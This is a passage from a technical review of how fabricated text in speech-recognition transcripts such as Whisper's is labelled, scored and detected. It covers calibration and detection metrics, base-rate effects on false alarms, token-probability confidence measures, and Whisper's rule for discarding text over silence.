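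None of the four scores isolates fabrications, as examples from the benchmark show. If a recognizer adds "with magical stones" to "They are playing chess outside", three of the eight words are insertions and the lexical score is 0.5 × 3/8 = 0.19. Rewording "They joined us for dinner" as "They came over to eat with us" keeps the meaning but gets a higher lexical score, 0.38. The semantic score correctly rates the insertion as worse than the rewording (0.29 and 0.17), but it gives 0.61 to a transcript that omits the "not" from "I can not rotate my neck". SHALLOW is better suited to measuring how badly a transcript misrepresents a speaker than to deciding whether text was invented. Koudounas and colleagues acknowledge that no one set of weights suits every application.

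*Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* labels tens of thousands of transcripts with a rule that counts a transcript as fabricated if its word error rate and its SHALLOW semantic score add up to more than 0.7. The researchers checked this rule against 1,950 transcripts that they had labelled by hand, 142 of which contained fabrications. The rule was right about 97.9% of the transcripts it flagged, but it found only 44.3% of those with fabrications. A perfect detector tested against such labels would therefore appear to be wrong in more than half of its flags. Fabrication rates based on the labels are also too low. The researchers report fabrications in 1.1% of English parliamentary speech, but the true figure is about 2.4% if the rule missed the same share there.

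Atwany and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o mini, compare each transcript with its reference and decide whether it contained a fabrication. The model agreed with a human annotator on 60% of a sample of 500 transcripts, while two human annotators agreed with each other on 71%. The sample contained only transcripts with word error rates above 60%, so this comparison gives little evidence of how well the model detects an invented phrase in an otherwise accurate transcript. When Barański and colleagues tried GPT-4o mini on HALAS, only 30% of the transcripts it flagged contained a fabrication.

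The absolute rates that Atwany and colleagues report could therefore be well off, but the differences between test sets are more informative because the same model judged them all. Whisper large-v3 had a rate of 0.3% on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, and 15.4% on the court recordings. The researchers also used the recognizers' internal representations to measure how far each test set was from LibriSpeech, and this distance correlated at 0.91 with the increase in fabrication. A test on clean audiobooks therefore gives little idea of how often a recognizer will fabricate text in a courtroom.

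Both kinds of label also depend on a correct reference. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, found errors in the references for 40% of the English test clips in VoxPopuli, a widely used set of parliamentary recordings. Many references leave out an opening "Thank you" before "Mr. President", so a recognizer that correctly writes the full greeting appears to have invented "thank you". Because "thank you" is also among the most common real fabrications, someone has to listen to the clip to tell whether it was spoken.

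Some recognizers have learned to reproduce these errors. Lebryk and colleagues tested eleven, and the six with the lowest word error rates on VoxPopuli reproduced 18% to 30% of the errors in its references. Recognizers with word error rates of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%. When the researchers silenced spoken numbers in LibriSpeech recordings, the top recognizers still wrote the right number about 40% of the time. A comparison with the reference would count those numbers as correct, although they were no longer in the audio.

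### Calibration measures

Once a test set has labels, a researcher needs a number that summarizes how well a score performs. *Expected calibration error* measures how far stated confidence is from observed accuracy. The researcher sorts $N$ items into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

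Calibration error takes the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy, so it doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low. It also doesn't measure how well the scores separate correct outputs from incorrect ones, so a recognizer that gives every item a confidence equal to its overall accuracy has an error of zero.

In *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025) improved calibration without improving discrimination much. They trained a small network to lower the confidence of tokens that Whisper had probably scored too high. In heavy noise, this cut the expected calibration error from 0.086 to 0.036, but the equal error rate fell only from 28.8% to 27.8%. They removed obvious fabrications before computing the scores, so their results mostly concern mishearings.

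*Normalized cross-entropy* combines calibration and discrimination. It measures how much the scores reduce uncertainty about which words are right, compared with knowing only the overall accuracy. Suppose $m$ of $M$ words are correct, $p = m/M$, and $c_w$ is the confidence of word $w$. Then

$$H = -m\log_2 p - (M-m)\log_2(1-p)$$

$$\text{NCE} = \frac{H + \sum_{\text{correct}} \log_2 c_w + \sum_{\text{wrong}} \log_2(1-c_w)}{H}$$

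Normalized cross-entropy approaches 1 as confidence scores become perfect. NIST's *A Tutorial introduction to the ideas behind Normalized cross-entropy* explains that it is 0 when every word's score equals the average accuracy, and that confident errors can make it negative. Suppose 90 of 100 words are correct, and a recognizer gives each correct word 0.95 and each wrong one 0.5. The result is 0.64. If one of the wrong words gets 0.999999 instead, the result falls to 0.24. This sensitivity is useful when a recognizer gives invented text very high confidence, but a low value doesn't show whether a few extreme scores or many mediocre ones caused it.

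### Detection measures

The AUC measures only ranking. If $s_f$ is the suspicion score of a random fabricated item and $s_n$ that of a random sound one,

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_f > s_n) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_f = s_n)$$

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) notes that the AUC ignores how often the underlying system is wrong. The AUC also summarizes performance across every possible threshold, including ones that no user would accept. A detector can have a high AUC and still perform poorly at a false-alarm rate of 1%, meaning that it flags 1% of correct items.

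The equal error rate describes a single threshold $t$, chosen so that

$$P(s_n \ge t) = P(s_f < t)$$

The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the false-alarm rate equals the share of fabrications missed. A user may want a very different balance between the two. The measure also doesn't account for how rare fabrications are. With an equal error rate of 10% and 100 fabrications in 10,000 segments, a detector catches 90 fabrications and raises 990 false alarms.

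Precision, recall and F1 also describe one threshold. With $TP$ for fabrications caught, $FP$ for false alarms and $FN$ for fabrications missed,

$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Recall doesn't count false alarms, so flagging everything gives a recall of 100%. F1 also takes in precision, which doesn't count missed fabrications, but it gives the two equal weight even when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. Both precision and F1 depend on how common fabrications are in the test set.

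Accuracy, the share of items classified correctly, is the least informative measure when fabrications are rare. On parliamentary speech, one score in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* caught only 6% of the fabrications but still had an accuracy of 96%, slightly lower than if it had flagged nothing.

A *risk-coverage curve* shows what happens to the output that a system keeps. Suppose it accepts an item when its confidence $c_i$ is at least $\tau$, and let $\ell_i$ be 1 if item $i$ contains a fabrication and 0 if it does not. Then

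$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[c_i \ge \tau], \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i \ell_i\,\mathbb{1}[c_i \ge \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[c_i \ge \tau]}$$

Suppose 14 of 1,000 segments contain fabrications, and the 100 segments with the lowest confidence include 9 of them. Withholding those 100 segments reduces coverage to 90% and risk from 1.4% to 0.56% (5/900), but it also withholds 91 segments without fabrications. The risk-coverage curve depends on both the quality of the score and the quality of the recognizer. A recognizer that fabricates text in only 0.5% of segments has a lower risk at full coverage, even if its confidence score is useless.

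Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it. Traub and colleagues show that this area gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. At low coverage, the system accepts few items, so one fabrication among the ten most trusted segments produces a risk of 10%. They propose dividing the number of undetected errors by all $N$ items instead of only the accepted ones, which removes the excess weight.

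### Rare fabrications and false alarms

A detector that does well on HALAS could still overwhelm a user with false alarms. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained on Whisper's internal activations that needs no reference transcript. On the HALAS test clips, it had 58.1% precision, 66.7% recall and 87.7% accuracy.

These figures are enough to work out the false-alarm rate $F$ and the share of clips with fabrications, $\pi$, because

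$$P = \frac{R\pi}{R\pi + F(1-\pi)}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = R\pi + (1-F)(1-\pi)$$

Solving the two equations gives $\pi$ ≈ 15% and $F$ ≈ 8.6%. Now suppose the detector has the same recall and false-alarm rate on 10,000 segments, 100 of which contain fabrications. That 1% share is close to the 1.4% that Koenecke and colleagues found.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 67 | 33 | 100 |
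| Sound | about 850 | about 9,050 | 9,900 |

Precision falls from 58% to about 7%, so a reviewer would check almost 14 segments for each fabrication found, compared with 100 without a detector. But if the system deleted every flagged segment, it would lose nearly 13 genuine segments for each fabrication it removed. For half the flags to be right at this recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.7%.

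Jasiński and colleagues' results show the same effect on a smaller scale. In cross-validation on the training clips, where each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, the detector's precision was 68.1%. The published figures imply that about 25% of those clips contained fabrications and that the false-alarm rate was 9.7%. On the test clips, the detector caught a larger share of fabrications and raised false alarms at a lower rate, but its precision was ten points lower because fewer of the clips contained fabrications.

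The estimate of 7% may be too pessimistic. HALAS contains unusually difficult audio, and a detector may raise fewer false alarms on clear speech. If the false-alarm rate fell to 2%, precision would be about 25%. In *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, one detector flagged 3.6% of parliamentary speech and 76% of telephone calls at the same threshold, which implies false-alarm rates of about 2% and 71%. Its recall was also lower on the parliamentary speech, which was the easier audio, at 57% compared with 96% on the calls. Users therefore have to measure both the false-alarm rate and recall on recordings like their own.

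### How a test can mislead

Researchers get inflated results if they choose a detector or threshold on the same clips they use for the final test. Barański and colleagues reduced this risk by dividing HALAS into 2,866 training clips and 745 test clips, with no meeting in both. But the test set contains only about 113 clips on which Whisper large-v3 fabricated text, so chance alone can shift a measured recall of 67% by about nine points in either direction. If a researcher tried twenty equally good detectors with unrelated errors on these clips, the best would appear to have a recall about eight points higher than it really does.

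Recordings without speech are popular test material because they need no annotators. As *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) explains, the correct transcript is empty, so any text is a fabrication. But a program that only detects whether someone is speaking would get a perfect score on a test that mixes these recordings with accurately transcribed speech. It would catch none of the sentences that Whisper invented when transcribing real speech in Koenecke and colleagues' interviews.

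Adding noise to recordings of real speech makes the test more realistic, but the results can still be hard to compare. Barański and colleagues tested a detector on data of this kind from *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), where every inserted word counted as a fabrication. It had an F1 of 77.3%, compared with 56.1% on HALAS. They concluded that HALAS was the harder test, but almost all of the difference in F1 comes from how common fabrications were. The published figures imply that 46% of the items in the noise test contained fabrications, compared with about 15% in HALAS. At 15%, the same recall and false-alarm rate would have given an F1 of about 58% on the noise test.

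Omissions are easy to overlook because annotators can only mark words that are in the transcript. In HALAS, a recognizer is not penalized for dropping a whole sentence, and one that returned nothing would have a fabrication rate of zero. SHALLOW's lexical formula gives an empty transcript of a real sentence a score of only 0.2 out of 1. An omission can even lower a recognizer's word error rate if the reference is missing the same words. Lebryk and colleagues found 1,113 reference errors in VoxPopuli, of which 441 were missing words. A test of abstention therefore also needs to count how many of the spoken words remain in the transcript after the system has withheld low-confidence words.

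## Reading a confidence from token probabilities

An end-to-end generator computes a probability for every token it outputs, so a confidence score based on these probabilities takes almost no extra computation. Like the word posteriors of a pipeline recognizer, token probabilities range from 0 to 1 and tend to be higher for correct words. But a token probability is weaker evidence than a word posterior that a word is correct, and some transcription services don't return token probabilities.

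### Token probabilities and word posteriors

A word posterior combines the probabilities of all the sentences in the word graph that contain the word at that point, whereas a token probability is conditioned on the tokens already generated in a single sentence.

In the earlier airline example, "fly to Boston" had a probability of 0.6, "fly to Austin" 0.3 and "fly two Austin" 0.1. Suppose a generator gives the sentences these probabilities, but picks its tokens partly at random and writes "fly two", where "two" has a probability of 0.1. "Austin" then has a probability of 1.0, because no other word can follow "fly two". This means that "Austin" is certain if "two" was right, but its posterior over the three sentences is only 0.4.

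Invented phrases can get high scores in the same way. If a recognizer invents "thank you for watching", any low score may appear only at the start of the phrase, where the text departs from the audio.

Huo and colleagues note that Whisper and similar recognizers produce no word graph, so the older scoring methods don't apply to them. Engineers can build a graph for an end-to-end recognizer, but this takes a lot of computing power, as Laptev and Ginsburg (2022) note in *Fast Entropy-Based Methods of Word-Level Confidence Estimation*. A pipeline recognizer's language model typically used only the previous few words, so paths with different beginnings could merge. In a generator with text feedback, such paths can't merge exactly because each token depends on all the text before it. An exact calculation would therefore have to score every possible transcript separately.

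It is also hard to tell how much of a token's probability comes from the audio. OpenAI's *Create transcription*, a reference page for developers, includes sample scores for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". Every word has a probability of at least 0.98, and "bright" has a probability of 1.0. Clear audio could produce such scores, but so could a network that had learned the song from text. The least probable token, at 0.75, is a comma, which has no sound of its own. In another sample, a patient with a painful knee asks to see a doctor. "Knee" and "doctor" have probabilities above 0.9999, while the opening "Hey" has a probability of 0.35.

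### What transcription services return

Developers who use a hosted service see only the scores that the vendor returns. Google Cloud's *Chirp 3 Transcription*, which describes the company's latest speech recognition model, lists word-level confidence as unsupported and says, "The API returns a value, but it isn't truly a confidence score." Yet Google Cloud's *Specify word-level accuracy confidence levels* explains how to request a confidence for each word from the same service. A developer who follows those instructions with Chirp 3 will receive plausible numbers without a warning that they aren't true confidence scores.

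OpenAI offers token log-probabilities only for gpt-4o-transcribe and gpt-4o-mini-transcribe. For its hosted version of Whisper, OpenAI's *Transcriptions* lists an average log-probability for each segment, but only start and end times for each word.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down all these models on February 26, 2027. OpenAI's *Speech to text* now recommends gpt-transcribe for recorded speech, but the log-probability option does not cover that model. OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) warns developers not to assume that gpt-transcribe accepts the response format that carried Whisper's segment scores. For live audio, OpenAI recommends gpt-live-transcribe, which returns no confidence scores, according to its *Realtime transcription*.

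Customers who rely on token probabilities will need another source of confidence scores by the end of February unless OpenAI adds scores to the new models. Whisper's weights are public, so developers who run it on their own computers can still read every token probability.

### From token scores to word scores

A developer with access to the full set of probabilities at each step can measure confidence in several ways. The simplest is the probability of the chosen token. The *margin* is the difference between the two highest probabilities. *Entropy* measures how widely the probability is spread over the whole vocabulary:

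$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

If the chosen token has a probability of 0.6, the remaining 0.4 could belong to a single other token or be spread over 40 tokens with 0.01 each.

| Measure | One rival | Forty rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Margin | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Entropy | 0.67 | 2.15 |

The top token's probability can be the same whether it has one strong alternative, as when two words sound alike, or many weak ones. The margin between the top two tokens is smaller in the first case, which indicates lower confidence, and entropy is higher in the second.

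A generator often writes a word as several tokens, so the next step is to combine their probabilities into one score for the word. If a word has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.6, their product is 0.51, the minimum is 0.6 and the mean is 0.82. A system with a threshold of 0.7 would flag the word if it used the product or the minimum, but accept it if it used the mean. The product is the probability of the whole word given the text before it, and it tends to fall as words get longer.

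*An Evaluation of Word-Level Confidence Estimation for End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (Oneață, Caranica and colleagues, 2021) compared these choices on a recognizer trained on 960 hours of audiobooks. The table shows each choice's AUC for separating correct words from incorrect ones.

| Test set | Word error rate | Product | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, easier | 2.7% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
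| Audiobooks, harder | 6.0% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| TED talks | 13.3% | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Sentences read by volunteers | 28.6% | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Oneață and colleagues warn against comparing scores between test sets, because the recognizer made different errors on each. Still, an AUC of 0.65 is poor, and it occurred on the recordings where users most needed help finding errors.

Across all the test sets, the mean did significantly worse than the product or the minimum. One reason is that it ignores word length, and longer words are more often wrong. In Laptev and Ginsburg's tests on the easier audiobooks, about 1% of words with one or two tokens were wrong, compared with 5.5% to 7.6% of words with more than six. Word length is little help in detecting the most common fabrications in HALAS, such as "thank you", because they consist of short, common words.

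### Fitting a temperature

Neural networks often give their preferred token too high a probability. *Temperature scaling* corrects this by dividing the network's raw scores, or logits, $z$ by a number $\tau$ before converting them to probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.75 and 0.25. Engineers choose the temperature that makes the scores best fit the errors observed on held-out recordings with correct transcripts.

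Temperature scaling never changes which token is the most probable at a given step, but it can change how the output words rank by confidence. In the earlier example, the chosen token had a probability of 0.6 whether it had one rival or 40. A temperature of 2 lowers that probability to 0.55 with one rival and to 0.16 with 40. Scaling can therefore improve discrimination as well as calibration.

It did so for Oneață and colleagues, who fitted temperatures on one set of TED talks and tested them on another. Scaling raised the AUC from 0.78 to 0.84 for entropy summed over each word's tokens, but only from 0.80 to 0.81 for the product of probabilities. The best AUC, 0.86, came from averaging scaled probabilities over 64 runs, each with random parts of the network switched off. The researchers also used a logistic function to convert word scores to probabilities of being correct, but did not measure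 how well calibrated these were.

### Entropy scores and words invented from noise

Laptev and Ginsburg looked for a score that would work without any training. They tested two recognizers, one based on connectionist temporal classification and the other a transducer, which also takes account of the text so far. Both were overconfident, so the researchers replaced ordinary entropy with a version that gives more weight to improbable tokens, called Tsallis entropy:

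$$H_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\Bigl(1-\sum_v p_v^{\alpha}\Bigr)$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes ordinary entropy. With $\alpha = 1/3$, the value they preferred, an alternative token with a probability of 0.001 adds 0.15 to the total, compared with 0.007 for ordinary entropy. They converted the result to a score between 0 and 1 and used the lowest score among a word's tokens as the word's confidence.

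They report that the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting wrong words was 1.5 to 4 times as large with this score as with the highest token probability. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. For the first recognizer on the harder audiobooks, the area rose from 0.32 to 0.47, a factor of about 1.5, and the AUC rose from 0.85 to 0.88.

The researchers also ran both recognizers on pure noise, where every output word is invented. They set each threshold to reject 5% of the correct words in the harder audiobooks, then measured how many of the invented words it rejected. For the first recognizer, the highest token probability rejected 36.8%, Tsallis entropy 37.7% and ordinary entropy 40.5%. Tsallis entropy was hardly better than the highest token probability here, although it was much better at finding wrong words in speech. It helped more with the transducer,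 where it rejected 38.6% of the invented words and ordinary entropy rejected 21.0%.

Even the best of these scores failed to reject about 60% of the words invented from noise. In Yao's test of a pipeline recognizer, likelihood ratios rejected about 90% of noise outputs but also rejected about 10% of real utterances. The tests used different recordings and thresholds, so the true gap between the methods could be smaller.

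Laptev and Ginsburg's results also show that calibration can differ greatly between two confidence measures that discriminate equally well. They tried two formulas for converting the transducer's Tsallis entropy to a score from 0 to 1. Both ranked the words identically, with an AUC of 0.86, but the expected calibration error was 0.03 with one and 0.29 with the other. They recommended the formula with the larger error because it spread the scores more widely, which gave users a broader range of useful thresholds.

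### Temperature scaling in heavy noise

Huo and colleagues applied temperature scaling only to some tokens. They trained one small network to flag tokens that were wrong but had a probability of at least 0.7, and another to choose a temperature for each flagged token. The temperature was always above 1, so the method could only lower a token's probability. It improved Whisper's calibration but barely improved its discrimination.

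The test audio consisted of 400 recorded sentences with added noise. The noise had the average pitch content of speech and a similar rise and fall in loudness, but contained no words. It was added at 29 levels, from 10 decibels quieter than the speech to 18 decibels louder. The table shows confident errors, which are wrong tokens with a probability of at least 0.7, as a share of all tokens.

| Speech level relative to noise | Calibration error before | After | Confident errors before | After |
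|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 to +10 dB | 0.041 | 0.034 | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| 0 to +5 dB | 0.036 | 0.046 | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| −5 to 0 dB | 0.038 | 0.076 | 5.1% | 3.8% |
| −10 to −5 dB | 0.057 | 0.052 | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| −15 to −10 dB | 0.112 | 0.061 | 12.7% | 7.6% |
| −18 to −15 dB | 0.240 | 0.135 | 22.4% | 10.2% |

Whisper was fairly well calibrated without recalibration until the noise was 5 to 10 decibels louder than the speech, although its word error rate began to rise at lower noise levels. At the loudest noise level, more than a fifth of its tokens were confident errors, and scaling reduced the number of these by over half.

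However, in moderate noise (up to 5 decibels louder than the speech), scaling doubled the calibration error. The networks were trained only on heavier noise, so they probably lowered many scores that were already about right. A user would have to know how noisy a recording was before deciding whether to apply scaling.

The flagging network found about 70% of the confident errors, but only about 30% of the tokens it flagged were confident errors. Many of the rest were presumably correct, so their scores fell along with those of the wrong tokens. This helps explain why the equal error rate in heavy noise hardly fell. A much simpler method, which uses one fixed temperature for each noise level, did slightly better on this measure (27.4% against 27.8%), although it barely improved calibration. Even in the lightest noise, Whisper's own token probabilities had an equal error rate of about 25%.

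Huo and colleagues also removed each input from their networks in turn. Calibration worsened most when they removed the token's identity, and much less when they removed its probability. The correction therefore seems to have depended heavily on which token Whisper had output, though the other inputs still carried some information about the token's probability.

The researchers had used simple signs to identify the fabrications they removed. These included a low average log-probability and a high estimated probability that the clip contained no speech. A fluent fabrication with high token probabilities would have passed this filter and counted as a series of ordinary wrong tokens, so the results can't show whether scaling lowered its scores.

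### Averages over a segment

Many systems give a whole segment or transcript one score. According to AssemblyAI's *How are word/transcript level confidence scores calculated?*, the company bases its word scores on model probabilities and averages them to score the transcript. Whisper averages the log-probabilities of the tokens in a segment, and OpenAI tells developers to consider the segment failed on this measure if the average is below −1, which corresponds to a geometric mean token probability of about 0.37.

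A long stretch of accurate text can hide a short fabrication in such an average. Suppose a segment has 27 accurate tokens with a probability of 0.95 and three invented ones with a probability of 0.2. The average log-probability is

$$\frac{27\ln 0.95 + 3\ln 0.2}{30} \approx -0.21$$

This is far above −1, so the segment passes. If each invented token had a probability of 0.2, 19 of the 30 tokens would have to be invented before the average fell below −1. Three invented tokens could bring it that low only if each had a probability of about 0.00007. A plain average of the probabilities has the same weakness. It is 0.875 for this segment, the same as for a segment in which every token has a probability of 0.875.

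Scoring each token separately would expose the three invented tokens, but it would also raise more false alarms. In OpenAI's knee example, "Hey" has a log-probability of −1.04, so a limit of −1 for single tokens would flag it, even though the transcript appears correct and the average for the whole sentence is −0.11. If 1% of correct tokens fell below some limit at random, 26% of accurate 30-token segments would contain at least one false alarm.

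*Detecting Whisper Hallucinations with Local Confidence Contrasts* (Corpataux, Scius-Bertrand and Wolf, 2026) proposes another measure, the Local Confidence Drop, which captures dips in confidence between neighbouring tokens. If two tokens with probabilities of 0.95 precede one of 0.2, the drop is large. If noise has lowered every token to about 0.4, there is no drop, although an average would make the whole segment look suspicious. The measure can therefore distinguish a local problem from generally poor audio.

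The researchers combined the measure with other features in a random forest, a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees. On FLEURS, a collection of sentences read aloud, the classifier achieved an average precision of 0.64 and consistently beat their baseline. Average precision summarizes precision across all levels of recall. Guessing would score the share of errors in the data, so 0.64 is a much better result when errors are rare. Corpataux and colleagues conclude that hallucinations appear as local breaks in confidence. But Atwany and colleagues' audiobook results showed that recognizers seldom hallucinate on clearly read speech, so many of the errors in FLEURS were probably misrecognized words rather than hallucinations.

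Confidence may drop only at the first token of an invented sentence if the rest follows naturally from it. Withholding only that token would leave most of the fabrication in place. If the whole output is a stock phrase with high probabilities throughout, confidence may not drop at all.

### Why the method worked in translation

In machine translation, the average log-probability has been a strong detector of fabrications. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, trained a German-to-English system and ran it on about 1.3 million unseen sentences. Professional translators labelled 3,415 translations, which the researchers picked mainly because at least one of several detectors scored them as suspicious. Of these, 2,048 were correct, 1,073 had ordinary errors and 294 contained what the researchers class as hallucinations. In one hallucination, a complaint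 about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm became a description of a hotel near the train station.

Each detector flagged roughly the worst-scoring 0.4% of all translations. The average log-probability, calculated like Whisper's segment score, found more of the 294 than any other detector that worked without a reference translation. It performed about as well as COMET, a trained quality measure that needs a reference. A version of COMET that needs no reference found less than half as many. Like Laptev and Ginsburg's entropy score, it was good at detecting ordinary errors but not as good at detecting fabrications.

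The average log-probability still raised many false alarms. The researchers examined 200 translations it had flagged, and 33% were correct. They also can't say how many confident fabrications it missed, because translations that every detector rated highly were unlikely to reach the translators.

The result may not carry over to speech. In 208 of the 294 cases, the translation was fluent but mostly or entirely unrelated to the source sentence, so low probabilities could occur throughout and pull down the average. Koenecke and colleagues found that Whisper, by contrast, often adds an invented sentence to an accurate one. The accurate tokens then keep the average up.

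The translation system also always had a clean sentence to translate, whereas a recognizer has to handle pauses and noise. *Whisper-CD* (Ahn, Chae and colleagues, 2026) reports that Whisper writes stock phrases such as "Thank you for watching" with high confidence when no one is speaking. An average log-probability can't detect a fabrication to which the network assigns a high probability. In translation, the average easily detected sentences unrelated to the source, even though many contained long phrases that were common in the training data.

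Noise also causes the opposite problem by lowering the probabilities of words that the recognizer got right. A low score on a telephone call may only reflect a bad line, so it is a less specific warning of an error than a low score on clean written text. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* makes the related point that detection methods developed for text models don't directly capture signals specific to audio.

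Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one language pair and a small network, and that systems built on large pretrained language models may behave differently. Such models have learned far more about which words usually follow each other, so systems built on them, including some recent speech recognizers, could give fluent fabrications higher probabilities.

A direct comparison on Whisper suggests that the average log-probability misses fabrications that a check against the audio can catch. *Residual Stream Contrast* notes that a Whisper transcript can remain plausible even without the audio. Its method feeds the same transcript through Whisper's decoder twice, once with the real audio and once with empty audio, and measures how much the decoder's internal activations change. If they hardly change, the text probably didn't depend on the recording.

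On 1,663 examples, this score had an AUC 0.051 higher than the average log-probability. The advantage was larger at a strict threshold, where it caught a further 18.6% of all fabrications with a false-alarm rate of 5%. However, computing it requires access to Whisper's internal activations, which hosted transcription services don't normally provide.

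## Rejecting audio that contains no speech

Token probabilities often fail to distinguish invented words from spoken ones, but a system can still avoid many fabrications by checking whether the audio contains speech. If it contains none, the correct transcript is empty, and the system can discard any text the network produced.

### Why generators write text over silence

*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* tested Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 recordings of animals, machines, weather, artificial noise and silence. Whisper produced words for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" accounted for 24.8% of these outputs and "thanks for watching" for another 10.3%. Rarer outputs included "subtitles by the amara org community".

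Healy (2025) collects similar reports from users in other languages in *The Sound of Silence*. In Arabic, Whisper transcribed complete silence as a credit for a translator called Nancy Qunqar. In German it produced a subtitle credit for the broadcaster ZDF, and in Romanian it produced a request for viewers to like and subscribe.

These phrases almost certainly come from video captions. Radford and colleagues filtered out captions that looked machine-generated or were in the wrong language, but a later inspection found many that were incomplete or out of sync with the audio. If a caption file shows a subtitler's credit over closing music, the network learns to output credits when it receives music. Radford and colleagues also trained Whisper to output a no-speech marker for segments without speech, but they used only a sample of those segments.

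Whisper's developers had already removed a similar error. Early versions guessed the speaker's name, usually wrongly, because many training captions included names. Brief extra training on captions without names stopped this.

The decoder makes the problem worse. It was trained to write fluent text, so when there is no speech to constrain the next token, the token's probability depends mostly on which words usually follow each other. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) compared Whisper large-v3 with a recognizer based on connectionist temporal classification, which does not use the text it has already produced to predict what comes next. On UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 street sounds lasting up to four seconds each, Whisper produced text for 99.97% of the clips and the other recognizer for 13.5%. The two also had different training data, so text feedback may not explain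 the whole gap.

Whisper's fabrication rate varies with the length of the clip. *Investigation* cut or joined the same 200 recordings to different lengths, and Whisper wrote words for 52% of the one-second versions, 12% of the ten-second versions and 62% of the thirty-second versions. The text often changed with the length too. A fabrication rate measured on four-second clips may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on longer recordings.

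Recognizers trained on Whisper's transcripts can inherit the fault. Zolkepli notes that developers usually filter out fabricated transcripts before training, so the training data includes few recordings whose correct transcript is empty. Speech collections also tend to leave out pauses. One search found Whisper's fabrications and loops in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, which consists of uncut YouTube audio, but in only 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, which draws on podcasts and YouTube but cuts its clips to fit the speech.

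### Whisper's rule for silence

OpenAI's open-source program for running Whisper includes a check for silence. It uses three numbers: the no-speech probability $p$, which is the probability of the no-speech marker; the average log-probability $\ell$ of the transcript's tokens; and the compression ratio $r$, which is the text's size divided by its size after gzip compression. Repetitive text compresses well, so a high ratio indicates looping.

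For each 30-second window, the program works as follows:

1. It reads $p$, which does not depend on the text that Whisper goes on to write.
2. It generates a transcript at temperature 0, which means always favouring the most probable tokens, and computes $\ell$ and $r$.
3. If $\ell$ is below −1 or $r$ is above 2.4, it tries again at a temperature of 0.2, and then at 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 if necessary. At these temperatures it picks tokens partly at random, which can break a loop.
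4. It discards the text if

$$p > 0.6 \quad\text{and}\quad \ell < -1$$

A copy of the program's settings on Mintlify, a documentation host, lists the same default thresholds. Two code changes refined the third step. OpenAI's *Avoid computing higher temperatures on no_speech segments* skips the retries for a window that looks silent, since new text cannot change $p$. This also stopped the program from retrying some looping transcripts that it went on to keep. OpenAI's *Bugfix* fixed this by counting a window as silent only if its average log-probability is too low. A high compression ratio can trigger a retry, but the program does not discard text because of it.

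Radford and colleagues added the condition on $\ell$ because they found the no-speech probability alone "not sufficient". The combined rule reduced the average word error rate on seven sets of long recordings from 10.6% to 10.2%.

OpenAI's API reference gives a different threshold for its hosted version of Whisper. Under that rule, a segment counts as silent if the no-speech probability is "higher than 1.0" and the average log-probability is below −1. No probability can exceed 1, so a developer who followed the rule literally would never mark a segment as silent. Some other software that runs Whisper omits the rule. Zolkepli reports that vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, has no setting for any of the three thresholds.

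### Why the rule lets fabrications through

Suppose a clip contains only music. Whisper gives it a no-speech probability of 0.95 but writes "thanks for watching", with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. The average log-probability is

$$\frac{\ln 0.5 + \ln 0.9 + \ln 0.9}{3} \approx -0.30$$

This is well above −1, so the program keeps the text despite the strong evidence that nobody spoke. The same condition keeps a quiet speaker's words when Whisper recognized them with confidence, and the rule can't distinguish the two cases. The rule also keeps any text with a no-speech probability of 0.6 or less, however improbable the tokens are.

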